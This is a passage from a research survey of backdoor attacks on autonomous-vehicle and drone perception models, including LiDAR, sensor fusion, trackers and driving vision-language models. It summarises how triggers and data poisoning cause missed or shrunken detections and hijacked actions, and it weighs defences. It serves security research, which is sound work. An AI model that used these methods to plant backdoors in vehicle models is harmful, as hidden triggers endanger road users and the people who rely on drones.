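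For a physical test, Liao and colleagues photographed real traffic cones on four closed roads, by day and by night, and gave the 100 images to a backdoored LaneATT model. The lane-shifting attack had a 57% success rate, compared with 74% in the digital test. The 74% figure is for the mud trigger, so the gap reflects a different trigger as well as the move to real scenes. When the researchers digitally added rain, blur or partial blockage to the photographs, the success rate fell to between 45% and 49%.

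No vehicle acted on these outputs. A car that checks its path against a map or satellite route might correct for a shifted lane. In Wong and colleagues' simulator tests, two of the driving programs made such a correction when a patch bent their predicted path.

Defences also worked poorly on the lane model. Fifty rounds of training on clean data lowered the success rate of the shifting attack only from 74% to 64%. Deleting 400 of the 512 neurons in the final convolutional layer cut it to 16%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 74% to 21%. A vision-language model asked to look for anomalies flagged only 6 of 100 poisoned images with cones and 3 of 100 with mud.

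### Everyday objects as triggers

Researchers have increasingly used everyday things such as cones and mud as triggers, rather than coloured squares. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists T-shirts, flower stickers, cargo bags and exercise balls among the triggers that researchers have used on detectors.

The strongest real-world results come from clothing triggers. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks* (Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 11,800 images and video frames in which ordinary T-shirts and hats act as triggers. When a trigger is nearby, the backdoored model stops drawing a box around the person. Across 19 real videos, the attack's success rate was close to 100% in most cases. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN resisted better when the attacker could only poison data, which agrees with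 the sign results. Using real footage of the trigger probably helped the attack, since the model did not have to generalise from a flat pasted picture to moving cloth.

Thermal cameras are vulnerable too. *Physical Backdoor* (Yin et al., 2024) used temperature-based triggers against thermal infrared detectors. Attack success rates peaked at 98.2% on digital benchmarks and 98.4% in tests with a real thermal camera at a road junction and a car park, so they don't always drop between digital and physical tests.

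*DETOUR* uses a mug as its trigger. Liu and colleagues photographed it from many angles and inserted the pictures into COCO images at different sizes and positions, so that the detector would respond to the mug wherever it appeared. They report a success rate across positions about 71% better than that of earlier attacks. The attacker controls the whole training process and poisons 30% of the images to make the detector misclassify objects, or 70% to make it miss them. The mug is a realistic trigger, but an attacker who could only place mugs in front of other people's cameras could not poison that much of the training data.

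Using an everyday object as the trigger has drawbacks for the attacker. Clean training images will also contain the object with correct labels, which weakens the rule the attacker wants the model to learn. The object may also set off the backdoor by accident during testing and reveal it. Liao and colleagues therefore describe triggers with a distinctive shape or colour, such as an unusual cone.

A fixed trigger object also affects every passing vehicle that runs the model. *FIGhost* (2025), a study of traffic-sign recognition, treats this as a limitation because the attacker cannot choose which vehicle to attack or when. Its own trigger uses fluorescent ink, and earlier work used laser points, both of which the attacker can activate when needed. A fixed trigger is easier for a fleet operator to investigate, because the same misreading will recur at the same place.

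Some recent attacks need no special object. In *Phantom* (CVPR 2026), the trigger is an interaction between ordinary objects in the scene, such as one overlapping another. The attack exploits non-maximum suppression, the step that discards duplicate boxes, and can change an object's class or position, hide it, or create a false one. *Phantom* reports that the attack works in physical settings and under existing defences. *CIS-BA* (2025) also uses interactions between objects as its trigger. A reviewer searching for odd stickers would find none in such training images, although an audit could still find the false labels.

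### The main studies compared

The success rates below are not a ranking, because the studies used different tasks, datasets and measures.

| Study | Attacker's access | Poisoning rate | Success | Realism of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, *BadDet* | Training images and labels | A small portion of the images | Misclassification: 80–94% on real signs in the 2026 retest | Originally digital only; later, images of real signs |
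| Doan and colleagues, Morphing | Training data | Chance of adding a triggered object to each empty part of a scene, so not comparable | Misclassification: 42–77% on real signs in the 2026 retest | Real triggers filmed from cars and drones |
| Dunnett and colleagues, *BadDet+* | Full control of training | 50% of images | Misclassification: 68–90%; disappearance: 60–85%, both on real signs | Images of real signs with real triggers |
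| Liao and colleagues, lane detection | Training data and knowledge of the model | 10% of images | Shifted lanes: 74% digitally, 57% with real cones | 100 photographs on closed roads |
| Liu and colleagues, *DETOUR* | Full control of training | 30% or 70% of images | Success across positions about 71% better than earlier attacks | Photographs of a real mug inserted into other images |

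## Backdoors in LiDAR and combined-sensor detection

Having LiDAR as well as a camera is the usual answer to a camera backdoor, but it doesn't reliably protect a car. Attackers may be able to backdoor the LiDAR detector easily too, and even if it is clean, the software combining the two sensors may rely on the backdoored camera model instead.

### From points to boxes

A LiDAR returns a list of points, each with three coordinates and an intensity, which is the strength of the reflected pulse. A detector usually first sorts the points into cells. PointPillars, a widely used design, sorts them into vertical columns and flattens each column into one square of a bird's-eye map. VoxelNet and SECOND use small boxes of space instead, which keeps more information about height. A neural network then turns the cells into features and proposes 3D boxes, each with a position, size, heading and confidence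 score.

LiDAR data contain no colour, so the colour of a yellow square cannot trigger a backdoor in a detector that uses only LiDAR. A trigger has to add points in a distinctive shape or place, or change how strongly a surface reflects. It also has to return enough points to be detected at a distance. The number of pulses that hit an object falls with the square of its distance, so a roof bag that returns 200 points at 10 m returns about 50 at 20 m and 12 at 40 m.

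### Ordinary objects on a car roof

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022) carried out the first study of this kind, *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. Their attacker supplies part of a developer's training data and knows the detector's design, but has no access to the training process. They poisoned 14% of the frames in KITTI, a public collection of driving scenes, by adding simulated objects to car roofs and deleting the boxes around those cars.

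When cars had a simulated ball 0.8 m across on the roof, the detector PIXOR missed 92% of them, PointPillars missed 83% and VoxelNet missed 63%. PIXOR still missed more than half when the researchers poisoned only 2% of the frames.

The physical tests went further than most camera studies. Zhang and colleagues drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR towards a Honda saloon, from 30 m away to 5 m. When the Honda had a cargo bag on its roof, the backdoored PIXOR detector missed it in 96% of 187 frames. With an exercise ball on the roof, the detector missed it in 97% of 130 frames. When they replaced the bag with a cardboard box or a suitcase, the detector still missed the Honda in 76% of frames. It had apparently learned to respond to a range of large objects on a roof. This makes the attack easier to carry out, but an ordinary roof box might also trigger the backdoor by accident and expose it.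 The physical results all come from one detector and one model of target car.

A reviewer can easily spot a car that has no box, so the researchers also tested a less visible version. They kept the boxes on all the real cars and attached the trigger to clusters of points that the detector processes much like cars but that people do not recognise as cars. When 50 people looked for vehicles in the poisoned frames, only 13.5% of their observations identified these clusters. This version still hid the Honda with the bag in 94% of frames.

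### A sign that reflects too well

The trigger in *MOBA*, from November 2025, is a much smaller plate, about 20 by 30 cm, mounted on the rear window and disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign. The strength of the plate's laser reflection activates the backdoor. The attacker alters labels and poisons 15% of the training frames, and needs to know the LiDAR's wavelength but not the detector's design. The tests used about 500 real recordings from a camera and a LiDAR.

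Paper signs with the same design scored between 46% and 51%, compared with 96% for the most effective coating. Because the signs share a design, someone reviewing only the camera images could not tell which one was dangerous.

*MOBA*'s main results are success rates of 90% to 94% on three LiDAR detectors, for an attack that shrinks the box around a car. The study defines success here as the proportion by which the boxes shrink, not the proportion of cars on which the attack worked. For the disappearance attack, the rate is the proportion of boxes that vanished, which was 95% on VoxelNet.

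A shrunken box can be dangerous even though the car still detects the object. Suppose a box 4 m long and 1.8 m wide shrinks by 75% in length and width around the same centre. The rear of the car ahead then seems 1.5 m further away than it is, and each side seems about 0.7 m further in. A planner could brake late or try to pass through a gap that does not exist.

Poisoning 5% of the frames instead of 15% lowered the shrinking score on VoxelNet from 94% to 70%. In a separate test, the attack scored 100% at close range, 80% at medium range and 100% at long range. The dip has no obvious physical cause, so the distance groups may have been small.

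### Correctly labelled scenes

Both of those attacks need false or missing labels. *MIRAGE* (Parsons, June 2026) instead uses clean-label poisoning and assumes the attacker knows nothing about the victim's detector. To design the trigger, the attacker trains a substitute detector on public data and adjusts a cluster of points until the substitute detects a car there. The attacker then adds the cluster to real cars in the training scenes.

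Parsons designed the trigger on 600 KITTI frames, and the 16 frames later poisoned came from the same group. This gave the attack some advantage, because a real attacker would not normally know which scenes a developer would use.

The 73% success rate at 0.5% poisoning was on PointPillars. Parsons placed the trigger on 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists, one per frame, and counted a success only if two things happened:

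- the detector no longer reported the pedestrian or cyclist;
- a car box with a confidence of at least 0.1 appeared within 3 m of the trigger, and was not simply a real car nearby.

The rate was 63% for pedestrians and 83% for cyclists, an average of 73%. As a control, Parsons repeated the poisoning and the test with a ball of randomly placed points.

| Detector and trigger | Replaced by a car | Vanished, no car nearby | Total disrupted |
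|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, designed trigger | 73% | 26% | 99% |
| PointPillars, random ball | 42% | 58% | 100% |
| SECOND, designed trigger | 47.5% | 27% | 74.5% |
| SECOND, random ball | 56.5% | 27.5% | 84% |

On PointPillars, the design of the trigger accounts for 31 of the 73 points. The design made no difference to whether the detector lost the person, because the random ball caused that every time. Parsons reports no test of either trigger on an untampered detector. This is a large gap in the evidence, because the trigger might hide a person from any detector, even one without a backdoor. It is a dense ball of 1,000 LiDAR points, about 2 m across, centred on a person who returns few points.

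The results on SECOND are weaker still. Parsons raised the poisoning rate to 10%, used a larger trigger and accepted a car box up to 5 m away, but the random ball still did better than the designed trigger. When Parsons required a confidence of 0.5, however, the designed trigger succeeded 25.5% of the time and the random ball 8%. Parsons suggests that SECOND resists the attack better because it keeps information about height, whereas PointPillars flattens a dense ball into a strong signal on its map.

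The poisoned PointPillars also scored 6.1 points lower on clean data than the published model it started from. Parsons attributes the loss to the extra training rather than the poison, because the random-ball version lost 7.7 points. Training on clean data for the same length of time would have shown which one caused the loss.

Parsons calls the attack physically plausible but leaves open whether it is practical, and has not built the trigger or tested it with a real LiDAR. The study illustrates a device that someone could mount on a bicycle, but it is about 0.4 m across and meant to make objects disappear from detection. A pedestrian would find it hard to carry the 2 m version, which produced the 73% figure, without attracting attention.

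*MIRAGE* is early evidence that correct labels do not rule out a LiDAR backdoor. The 2022 road tests are much stronger evidence that such an attack would work on a street.

### Whether a second sensor helps

Zhang and colleagues named sensor fusion as the obvious defence against their attack. How well it works depends on the stage at which the software combines the sensors' readings.

Late fusion software has to match boxes from separate detectors that belong to the same object. Khan and colleagues describe a common rule, which pairs two boxes if they overlap by more than a set amount. Suppose a camera detector draws a box 100 pixels wide and 80 high around the car ahead, and the LiDAR box covers the same area when projected onto the image. If a trigger shrinks the LiDAR box to 25 by 20 pixels, the boxes share only 500 of 8,000 pixels, an overlap of about 6%. If the rule requires 50%, the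 software no longer treats them as the same car.

If the software acts on unpaired boxes, it will still brake for the car ahead based on the camera's box, though its distance estimate may be worse. If it discards unpaired boxes, it will miss the car.

In early fusion, one network receives data from both sensors, so there are no separate LiDAR and camera detections to compare. Training determines how much weight the network gives each sensor. An attacker can therefore add training examples that combine a LiDAR scan containing the trigger, an unaltered camera image and a false label. To fit those examples, the network has to learn to follow the trigger even when the image clearly shows a car.

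*MOBA* tested backdoor attacks on MVX-Net, a network that combines camera and LiDAR features before detection. The shrinking attack had a 96% success rate, slightly higher than on the LiDAR-only detectors, so the clean camera image gave no visible protection. The disappearance attack succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 95% on VoxelNet. The camera may have helped prevent disappearance, but the two networks also differ in other ways.

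### A trigger that only the camera can see

An attacker can instead put the trigger in the camera image and leave the LiDAR scan clean. *BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three fusion networks, again with altered labels and 15% of the training data poisoned. The trigger was a digital square of 15 by 15 pixels. The table shows how often three earlier camera attacks and the new one succeeded in shrinking the boxes around cars.

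| Fusion network | Optimised trigger (2018) | BadDet (2022) | UntarOD (2023) | BadFusion (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net | 49.5% | 39.3% | 46.7% | 95.3% |
| Focals Conv-F | 5.5% | 6.9% | 7.9% | 90.5% |
| EPNet | 95.5% | 5.9% | 92.0% | 92.4% |

The earlier attacks failed almost completely on Focals Conv-F because networks like it look up image features only where a LiDAR point lands, so they ignore most of a small trigger. Even with *BadFusion*, the network usually used only 25 to 35 of the trigger's 225 pixels. On MVX-Net, the earlier attacks mostly taught the network to shrink boxes whether or not the trigger was present. Its accuracy on clean data fell from 94% to between 19% and 65%, which any acceptance test would catch.

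EPNet blends in neighbouring pixels around each LiDAR point, a step its designers chose to improve accuracy. This was apparently enough for two of the earlier attacks to succeed. A buyer can't assume that a fusion network resists camera triggers without testing that network.

*BadFusion* adapted the trigger to survive the step that combines the sensor data, and the attack then worked on all three networks. It also made cars disappear from MVX-Net's output 90% to 95% of the time. Chaturvedi and colleagues tested it only on altered images. The same group produced *MOBA*, so most of the evidence on backdoored fusion comes from one team, and neither study tested late fusion.

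A second sensor helps most when its detector was trained on separately sourced data and the car brakes for anything that either detector reports. Separate detectors can still fail together if they are trained on the same labels. For example, if an attacker removes the labels for every car with a cargo bag on its roof, both detectors could learn to ignore those cars, because the bag appears in both sensors' data.

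A backdoored detector misses a car, but the car's LiDAR points are still in the scan, and a roof bag adds more. Autoware's obstacle step does not depend on the neural network, so it should still detect the car.

### Perception shared between vehicles

Some researchers want vehicles to share perception data by radio, so that a car can detect a pedestrian hidden from its own sensors. *CP-uniGuard* (2025) describes a scheme in which each vehicle's network converts its sensor data into a grid of features and transmits it. The receiver aligns the grid with its own position, merges it with its own features and detects objects in the result. *Malicious Agent Detection for Robust Multi-Agent Collaborative Perception* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) warns that this exchange makes shared perception more vulnerable than a single vehicle's. *DATA* (2025) points out that features from different vehicles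 do not match exactly because their LiDARs differ in the number of beams and in mounting height. Developers can train the receiving network to adapt to such differences. According to Parsons, a 2025 attack called BadMDA exploits that training. A malicious participant sends crafted features, with no false labels, and the victim's network learns to miss objects when a trigger is present. This backdoor would stay in the network's weights after the attacker had gone, whereas false data sent to a car in traffic does harm only while the attacker is transmitting. The attacker needs inside knowledge of the victim's network, which Parsons considers unrealistic for mainstream self-driving systems. That could change if manufacturers agreed on a common feature format, since every participant would then know part of the design.

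## Backdoors in drone perception

Many drones carry no LiDAR, so a single camera and one neural network may determine where the aircraft lands or whom it follows. Very few studies test backdoors in such networks. One covers landing pads, and another covers military vehicles, photographed mostly from the ground. Doan and colleagues filmed triggered objects from drones, but they recorded only the detector's output. No published experiment appears to have flown a drone with a backdoored perception model. Most of the remaining evidence comes from driving data, general video and robot arms.

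### The landing-pad experiment

For *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing*, Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) filmed landing pads from a custom-built aircraft and extracted more than 5,000 images. They used 60% for training and the rest for validation and testing. They inserted a small chessboard pattern into 30% of the training images, roughly 900 of 3,000, and gave those images false labels, such as "unsafe" for a safe pad.

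The trained model was 96.4% accurate on clean images and 73.3% accurate on images with the trigger pattern. That drop is a weak result for an attacker who controls almost a third of the training data.

Overall accuracy doesn't measure how often the attack succeeded. The network's 15,241,025 parameters are consistent with a single yes-or-no output. If half the triggered images showed safe pads and the pattern affected only those, an overall accuracy of 73.3% would mean about 50% accuracy on the pads, so the attack would have worked on roughly half of them. Ahmari and colleagues report neither the mix of images nor an attack success rate. They also don't report an untampered model's accuracy on the same triggered images, so the backdoor may not have caused all of the drop.

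The paper reports assessing DroNet, an earlier network for drone navigation, but it describes training VGG16, a general image classifier, starting from weights learned on everyday photographs. The result is therefore weak evidence about DroNet itself. The images also came from videos, in which neighbouring frames look almost identical. If frames from one video ended up in both the training and test sets, the model may do worse on pads it has never seen than it did in the test.

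No one flew the aircraft using this model. In a real descent, the camera would capture the pad many times, and the pattern would look larger as the aircraft came down. With an error rate of 26.7% per frame, a majority vote over nine frames would be wrong on about 6% of approaches if the errors were independent, but on about 27% if all nine frames gave the same result.

### Military vehicles in the TNO study

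Liezenga and colleagues, from the Dutch research institute TNO, found so few public military images that they built their own dataset, MilCivVeh. It has 1,456 images from public online sources, with 2,438 objects labelled as civilian car, military truck or military tank.

The researchers adapted the global misclassification attack that Chan and colleagues introduced in *BadDet*. A coloured patch in the image is meant to make the detector classify every object as a military truck. They added the patch digitally, falsified the labels, and fine-tuned two public detectors on the altered data. The table gives the range of results over nine patch sizes. The F1 score combines the share of reported objects that are correct with the share of real objects that the detector finds.

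| Detector | Images poisoned | Attack success rate | F1 score on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | – | 94.2% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3–28.9% | 77.4–86.0% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0–52.2% | 62.0–75.1% |
| YOLOv10 | None | – | 94.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9–92.2% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9–86.1% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 64.6–76.7% |

An acceptance test would probably catch the more successful versions of the attack, because the F1 score on clean images fell by about 18 points or more at a poisoning rate of 40%. Even these versions may not have created a backdoor, because in many cases the detectors labeled objects as military trucks just as often in images without the patch. With so many false labels in the training data, the detectors may have learned only that many vehicles are trucks, which would be ordinary poisoning.

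Liezenga and colleagues doubt that the attack is practical in this form. Someone inspecting the data could notice that 20% or more of the labels were wrong. Success also varied with patch size in no clear pattern, so an attacker would need trial and error on a model they probably could not access. The researchers still consider military detectors vulnerable, and think even a 17% success rate could be an operational problem.

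The original BadDet attack was more successful on two collections of everyday photographs, reaching 48.5% and 75.7%, also with YOLOv3 and 30% poisoning. MilCivVeh is too small and too unlike aerial footage to show which result to expect on a military drone. Liezenga and colleagues warn that clean-label attacks, already effective on image classifiers, would be a much greater risk if someone made them work on detectors. Parsons has since reported an early version of such an attack for LiDAR.

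### Scanning a dataset with AutoDetect

The TNO team also built a scanner, AutoDetect, that looks for patches in a dataset before anyone trains on it. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs reconstructs familiar textures well but strange patches badly. AutoDetect averages the reconstruction error within each small square of an image and flags the image if the highest average is unusually high compared with those from trusted clean images. For MilCivVeh, 99 clean images were enough for this comparison.

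Each score below is the chance that a scanner rates a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Scanner | COCO (everyday scenes) | MilCivVeh | Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.941 | 0.970 |
| PAD, which locates and removes patches | 0.633 | 0.902 | 0.725 |
| PaDiM, from factory inspection | 0.637 | 0.538 | 0.555 |
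| TRACE, which examines the trained detector | 0.924 | – | 0.939 |

The TRACE scores come from its developers' own tests on YOLO. In the AutoDetect tests, every image appeared once with a patch and once without, so half the images were poisoned. Real datasets should contain a far smaller share of poisoned images. If 50 of 10,000 images were poisoned, a scanner that caught 95% of them but also flagged 5% of the clean ones would flag about 545 images, fewer than one in ten of them poisoned. A person could review those much faster than all 10,000, but would still have to recognise the patch.

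AutoDetect is much weaker on small patches. At its standard setting, its score on COCO fell from 0.965 for patches 25 pixels wide to 0.527 at 15 pixels and 0.503 at 10, which is no better than guessing. Liezenga and colleagues question whether such small patches can affect a detector enough to matter. But in their attack tests at 30% poisoning, the best result came from the 10-pixel patch on YOLOv10 and the 15-pixel patch on YOLOv3. If those results reflect the patch and not just the false labels, AutoDetect misses the patch sizes that worked best in those tests.

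A patch showing a banana was also harder for AutoDetect to find than one showing a chessboard. The researchers expect AutoDetect to fail against attacks that do not use patches. They did not remove the flagged images and retrain, so it is unclear how much AutoDetect would weaken a backdoor.

### Detection from above

A 2023 round of NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* included backdoored object detectors for aerial images. NIST supplied 128 models trained on synthetic street scenes and on DOTA, a collection of aerial images. Half of the models had a backdoor that causes misclassification. Researchers can use the set to test software that looks for backdoors, but it does not measure how well a trigger on the ground works on a drone overhead.

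Earlier work mostly used satellite and aerial images with digital triggers. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, describe an attack in which a white patch made a model misclassify satellite images. *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) extended the idea to models that label every part of an aerial image, and used a trigger that is harder to see. Xu and colleagues listed object detection and physical triggers as open questions. Doan and colleagues have since begun to address both with drone footage, but only for vehicle detection.

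Physical triggers are harder to use against a drone flying high because they cover fewer pixels in its camera image. Suppose an image 4,000 pixels wide covers 120 m of ground. Each pixel covers 3 cm, so a sign 30 cm wide spans 10 pixels. If the software shrinks the image to 640 pixels wide before detection, the sign spans fewer than two pixels and the detector may miss it. Software that cuts the image into full-resolution tiles would keep all 10. Testers therefore have to try triggers at the heights where the drone will fly, with the same image processing it will use in flight.

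### Trackers that follow the wrong box

A drone that follows a person depends on a visual tracker, which starts from a box around the target and finds that target in each new frame. The best-known attacks on drone trackers are evasion attacks, including the FlyTrap umbrella and the earlier digital attack in *Ad2Attack* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2022). Backdoor research on trackers has mostly used general video collections.

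Backdoor attacks on visual object trackers have moved from needing control of training towards needing only poisoned data. In *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (2022), the attacker altered the training procedure. The tracker lost its target after the trigger appeared on the target in only one or a few frames, and the researchers tested this physically as well as digitally. In *BadTrack* (2023), Huang, Yu and colleagues instead poisoned part of the training videos, placing the trigger in the background. Zhang, Pu and colleagues report in *TSBA* (2026) that a data-only attack works on several kinds of tracker, including transformers, and withstands several defences.

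*Poison-Only and Targeted Backdoor Attack Against Visual Object Tracking* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant result for a drone that follows a target. Its trigger can make the tracker's box shrink, grow or drift along a chosen path. In one test, the size ratio of the box was about 1.05 for an untampered tracker and 0.73 for a backdoored one. With the trigger set to enlarge the box, the ratio rose to as much as 1.78.

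Clean-label poisoning, which leaves the labels correct, shrank the box as much as dirty-label poisoning when the attacker poisoned whole videos, but barely shrank it when the attacker poisoned scattered frames. A developer who audits individual frames should therefore also check whether any video contains the same odd pattern throughout.

As with FlyTrap, a shrunken bounding box would make the drone move closer. If the box were 73% of its proper height, a drone following from 12 m would move in to about 9 m. This assumes the error stays constant as the view changes, which nobody has tested in flight.

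### Thermal and event cameras

Drones often carry thermal cameras for work at night. Yin et al. designed one backdoor that affects a particular object and another that affects a wider range. They found that the trigger's temperature mattered more than its size, material or concealment. None of their high success rates came from drone tests. From the air, a small warm object may fill less than a pixel and blend into its surroundings.

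An event camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel, which saves power and suits fast movement. Some researchers pair it with a spiking neural network, which also computes mainly when something changes. The amount of computation therefore depends on the scene, and an attacker can exploit this to slow the system down without changing its outputs.

In *Event Burst Trigger*, Baek, Lee and Lee (2026) backdoored SpikeYOLO, a detector for event cameras, by adding triggers and many overlapping false boxes to the training data. When the trigger appeared later, the detector proposed thousands of objects, and non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicates, had to compare them. Few false boxes reached the final output.

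In the strongest version, with 20% of the training samples poisoned, this step took about 40 times as long. Because it had originally taken only 0.17 milliseconds, the total time per frame rose by 16%, from 42.6 to 49.5 milliseconds, although Baek and colleagues give the increase as 22%. A drone flying at 15 metres per second would travel about 10 cm in the extra 6.9 milliseconds. The same version lowered mean average precision on clean data from 0.67 to 0.57, which an acceptance test could reveal.

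The trigger's effect may matter more on a small onboard computer that also runs other software. On one such computer, the trigger raised the processor's minimum load from 53% to 75%. Limiting the number of proposed boxes would cap the delay but could cause missed detections. The data came from city driving, and the researchers inserted the triggers digitally.

### Drones that fly from instructions

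Some experimental drones take instructions in ordinary language. *Grounded Vision-Language Navigation for UAVs with Open-Vocabulary Goal Understanding* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model rewrites the instruction, a vision-language model finds the image that best matches the goal, and a planner generates the flight path. A backdoor in either model could send the drone to the wrong place even if the planner worked correctly.

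There appears to be no published test of this on a drone. The nearest evidence comes from robot arms that turn images and instructions into movements:

- In *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026), a trigger word at the start of a written instruction makes the arm move to a fixed position instead of doing its task.
- *AttackVLA* (2025) introduces a backdoor that makes a robot carry out a long sequence of actions chosen by the attacker. Earlier attacks mainly disrupted its movements or opened its gripper.
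- *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports control over a robot's whole trajectory with only 1% of the data poisoned.

An attacker can use a trigger word only by getting it into an instruction. If a drone accepts typed orders over a secure link, only an insider or an intruder could do this. A drone that obeys any nearby voice would be much more exposed. An attacker who uses a visual trigger doesn't need access to the instructions.

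### Other attacks called backdoors

Searches for drone backdoors also turn up attacks that don't involve training. *SSD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "backdoor" for false satellite-navigation signals that an attacker sends when the drone changes its motion, such as in a turn. The drone combines satellite and motion readings with a conventional algorithm, so there are no learned weights to tamper with. Retraining the camera model would not stop this attack, and a drone that authenticates satellite signals could still have a learned backdoor. *DroneTROJAN* (Calzada, Awal and colleagues, 2026) studies "Trojans" in a drone's electronics.

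Xu and colleagues describe a closer case, in which an attacker tampered with a learned policy that decides how a group of drones shares computing work. This cut the policy's performance by about half. The attack did not use a trigger or affect perception.

### Small datasets and ready-made parts

Developers of specialised drones often have little data of their own. Fifteen altered images would make up 1% of the MilCivVeh dataset but only 0.0015% of a collection of a million, so an attacker needs access to far fewer images to reach a given poisoning rate in a small dataset. A small dataset is also easier to check. At ten seconds an image, one person could look through all of MilCivVeh in about four hours.

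Developers lose that advantage if they start with someone else's model or a large public dataset. Xu and colleagues explain that researchers often reuse both because labelling aerial images takes so long. A backdoor in one popular detector could therefore end up in drones from many companies.

A cheap vision module, with the camera, chip and trained tracker already installed, poses the same problem as a carmaker's sealed camera. A buyer who knows the module's country of origin may still not know who trained the model. Rout and Kumar (2025) survey the security of off-the-shelf drones in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*, covering attacks on hardware, software, communications and sensors. A backdoored module spans several of these categories, because the weights arrive with the hardware and the trigger enters through a working camera. Separate checks of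 the circuit board, program code and radio link could therefore all miss the backdoor.

### Battlefield data and captured aircraft

In war, the enemy controls much of what a drone films. Liezenga and colleagues note that an adversary could put patches on vehicles or buildings that it expects the other side to record. As with stickers on real stop signs, patches on the adversary's own tanks would not create a backdoor if labellers still marked the tanks as tanks. Decoys could lead to some false labels if analysts mistook them for real vehicles.

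Ukraine collects battlefield images to train AI models. Sharing such collections lets developers train on scenes that peacetime datasets lack, but it also lets one bad contribution reach many developers. No public report appears to document a backdoor planted this way. A sensible precaution is to record which unit supplied each image, when and where it was taken, and who or what labelled it. Developers also need a test set that contributors cannot alter.

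Rapid retraining leaves little time for such checks. If a team updates its model every week to keep up with new camouflage, a poisoned image could affect drones in the field within days. Frequent updates also let the team replace a bad model quickly, if it can find and remove the poisoned images. Drones that keep learning in flight are harder to investigate because they may lack the bandwidth to send every change to their models back to the ground.

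A captured drone may contain a working copy of the model, so an attacker planning an evasion attack no longer has to guess how the network behaves. Capturing one drone does not plant a backdoor in the others, but an attacker who has already poisoned the training data can use the copy to check whether the poisoning worked and which physical triggers activate the backdoor. Encrypting the weights makes the model harder to copy, but an attacker with an intact drone could still show objects to its camera and watch how it responds.

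## Backdoors in driving models that reason, predict and plan

A detector outputs a list of objects, and other software decides how the vehicle should respond to them. Many newer driving models handle part of that decision. A vision-language model can describe a scene and suggest an action, a world model predicts how the scene will develop, and an end-to-end model turns sensor data directly into a path or a steering command. A backdoor in any of these models can affect the vehicle's movement more directly than one in a detector.

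### Which vehicles use them

Waymo's robotaxis already use both a learned driving model and a vision-language model. Most other projects are at an earlier stage. In September 2026, Mercedes-Benz signed a production agreement to put software from Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end driving systems, into future cars, according to Vimal (2026) in *Mercedes-Benz, Wayve agree production deal for AI driving system*. Bolt, Lucid, Volvo Cars, Einride and others are building vehicles on NVIDIA's Hyperion computers and sensors, according to Potter in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*. They can add NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving software or use their own. A newer model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, reasons about causes and outputs the driving action, according to the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 in *英伟达博客发声* (2026). None of these vehicle projects was running as a full commercial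 service in October 2026.

NVIDIA published the weights of Alpamayo 1 and the code to run it, but not its 80,000 hours of training data or its training recipe, according to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026). A developer who downloads the model therefore can't search the data for triggers or repeat the training to see whether it produces the same weights. KE:SAI released a much smaller driving model with its full recipe. It trains in under a day on one eight-processor server, so an outside lab could afford to repeat the work.

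### Aiming at an action

An attacker who backdoors a sign detector chooses a wrong label, and the harm depends on how the planner reacts to it. With an end-to-end model, the attacker can choose the driving action directly, such as a sudden left turn. The poisoned training examples pair the trigger with a false driving action, but their object labels can all be correct.

An end-to-end model may also produce no boxes for a tester to check. If the model outputs a written explanation of its decisions, the tester can check that instead, but the attacker can poison the explanation too. In *FIGhost*, the false training answers included matching reasons, so a backdoored model that output advice to stop could also output a reason for stopping.

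### Graffiti and a change of language

In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (April 2026), Wang, Liang and colleagues combined two triggers: graffiti on a wall in the camera's view, and a question in Chinese instead of English. They targeted DriveVLM, a small model that answers questions about driving scenes. (A different driving system has the same name.) They fine-tuned versions with 235 million and 769 million parameters on DriveLM-nuScenes, a public set of questions and answers about images from six cameras around a car. They used an image generator to add the graffiti.

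The table gives the attack success rate at three poisoning rates, for both triggers together and for models trained with only one of them.

| Trigger | Model | 2.5% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti and Chinese | Smaller | 75% | 85% | 100% |
| Graffiti and Chinese | Larger | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| Chinese only | Smaller | 60% | 95% | 100% |
| Chinese only | Larger | 95% | 90% | 100% |
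| Graffiti only | Smaller | 10% | 15% | 65% |
| Graffiti only | Larger | 5% | 10% | 20% |

The attack's effect comes almost entirely from the change of language. This makes it less of a threat from the roadside, because someone with a spray can controls only the graffiti. In most cars, the driving software would write the questions, so the attacker would also need access to that software. A car that passes passengers' spoken requests to the model would be more exposed.

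Every success rate in the study is a multiple of 5%, so the test set may have had only 20 triggered examples. If so, one example changes the rate by five percentage points, and the differences between the two models mean little.

The backdoor had mixed effects on the models' normal answers, although Wang and colleagues report an improvement. BLEU-1, which measures overlap with the reference answers, rose from 62.0 to between 63.5 and 65.5 on the smaller model, but two similar measures, ROUGE-L and CIDEr, fell on both models at every poisoning rate. Most of the changes were small enough for a buyer to overlook. The test used recorded images, and no vehicle acted on the answers.

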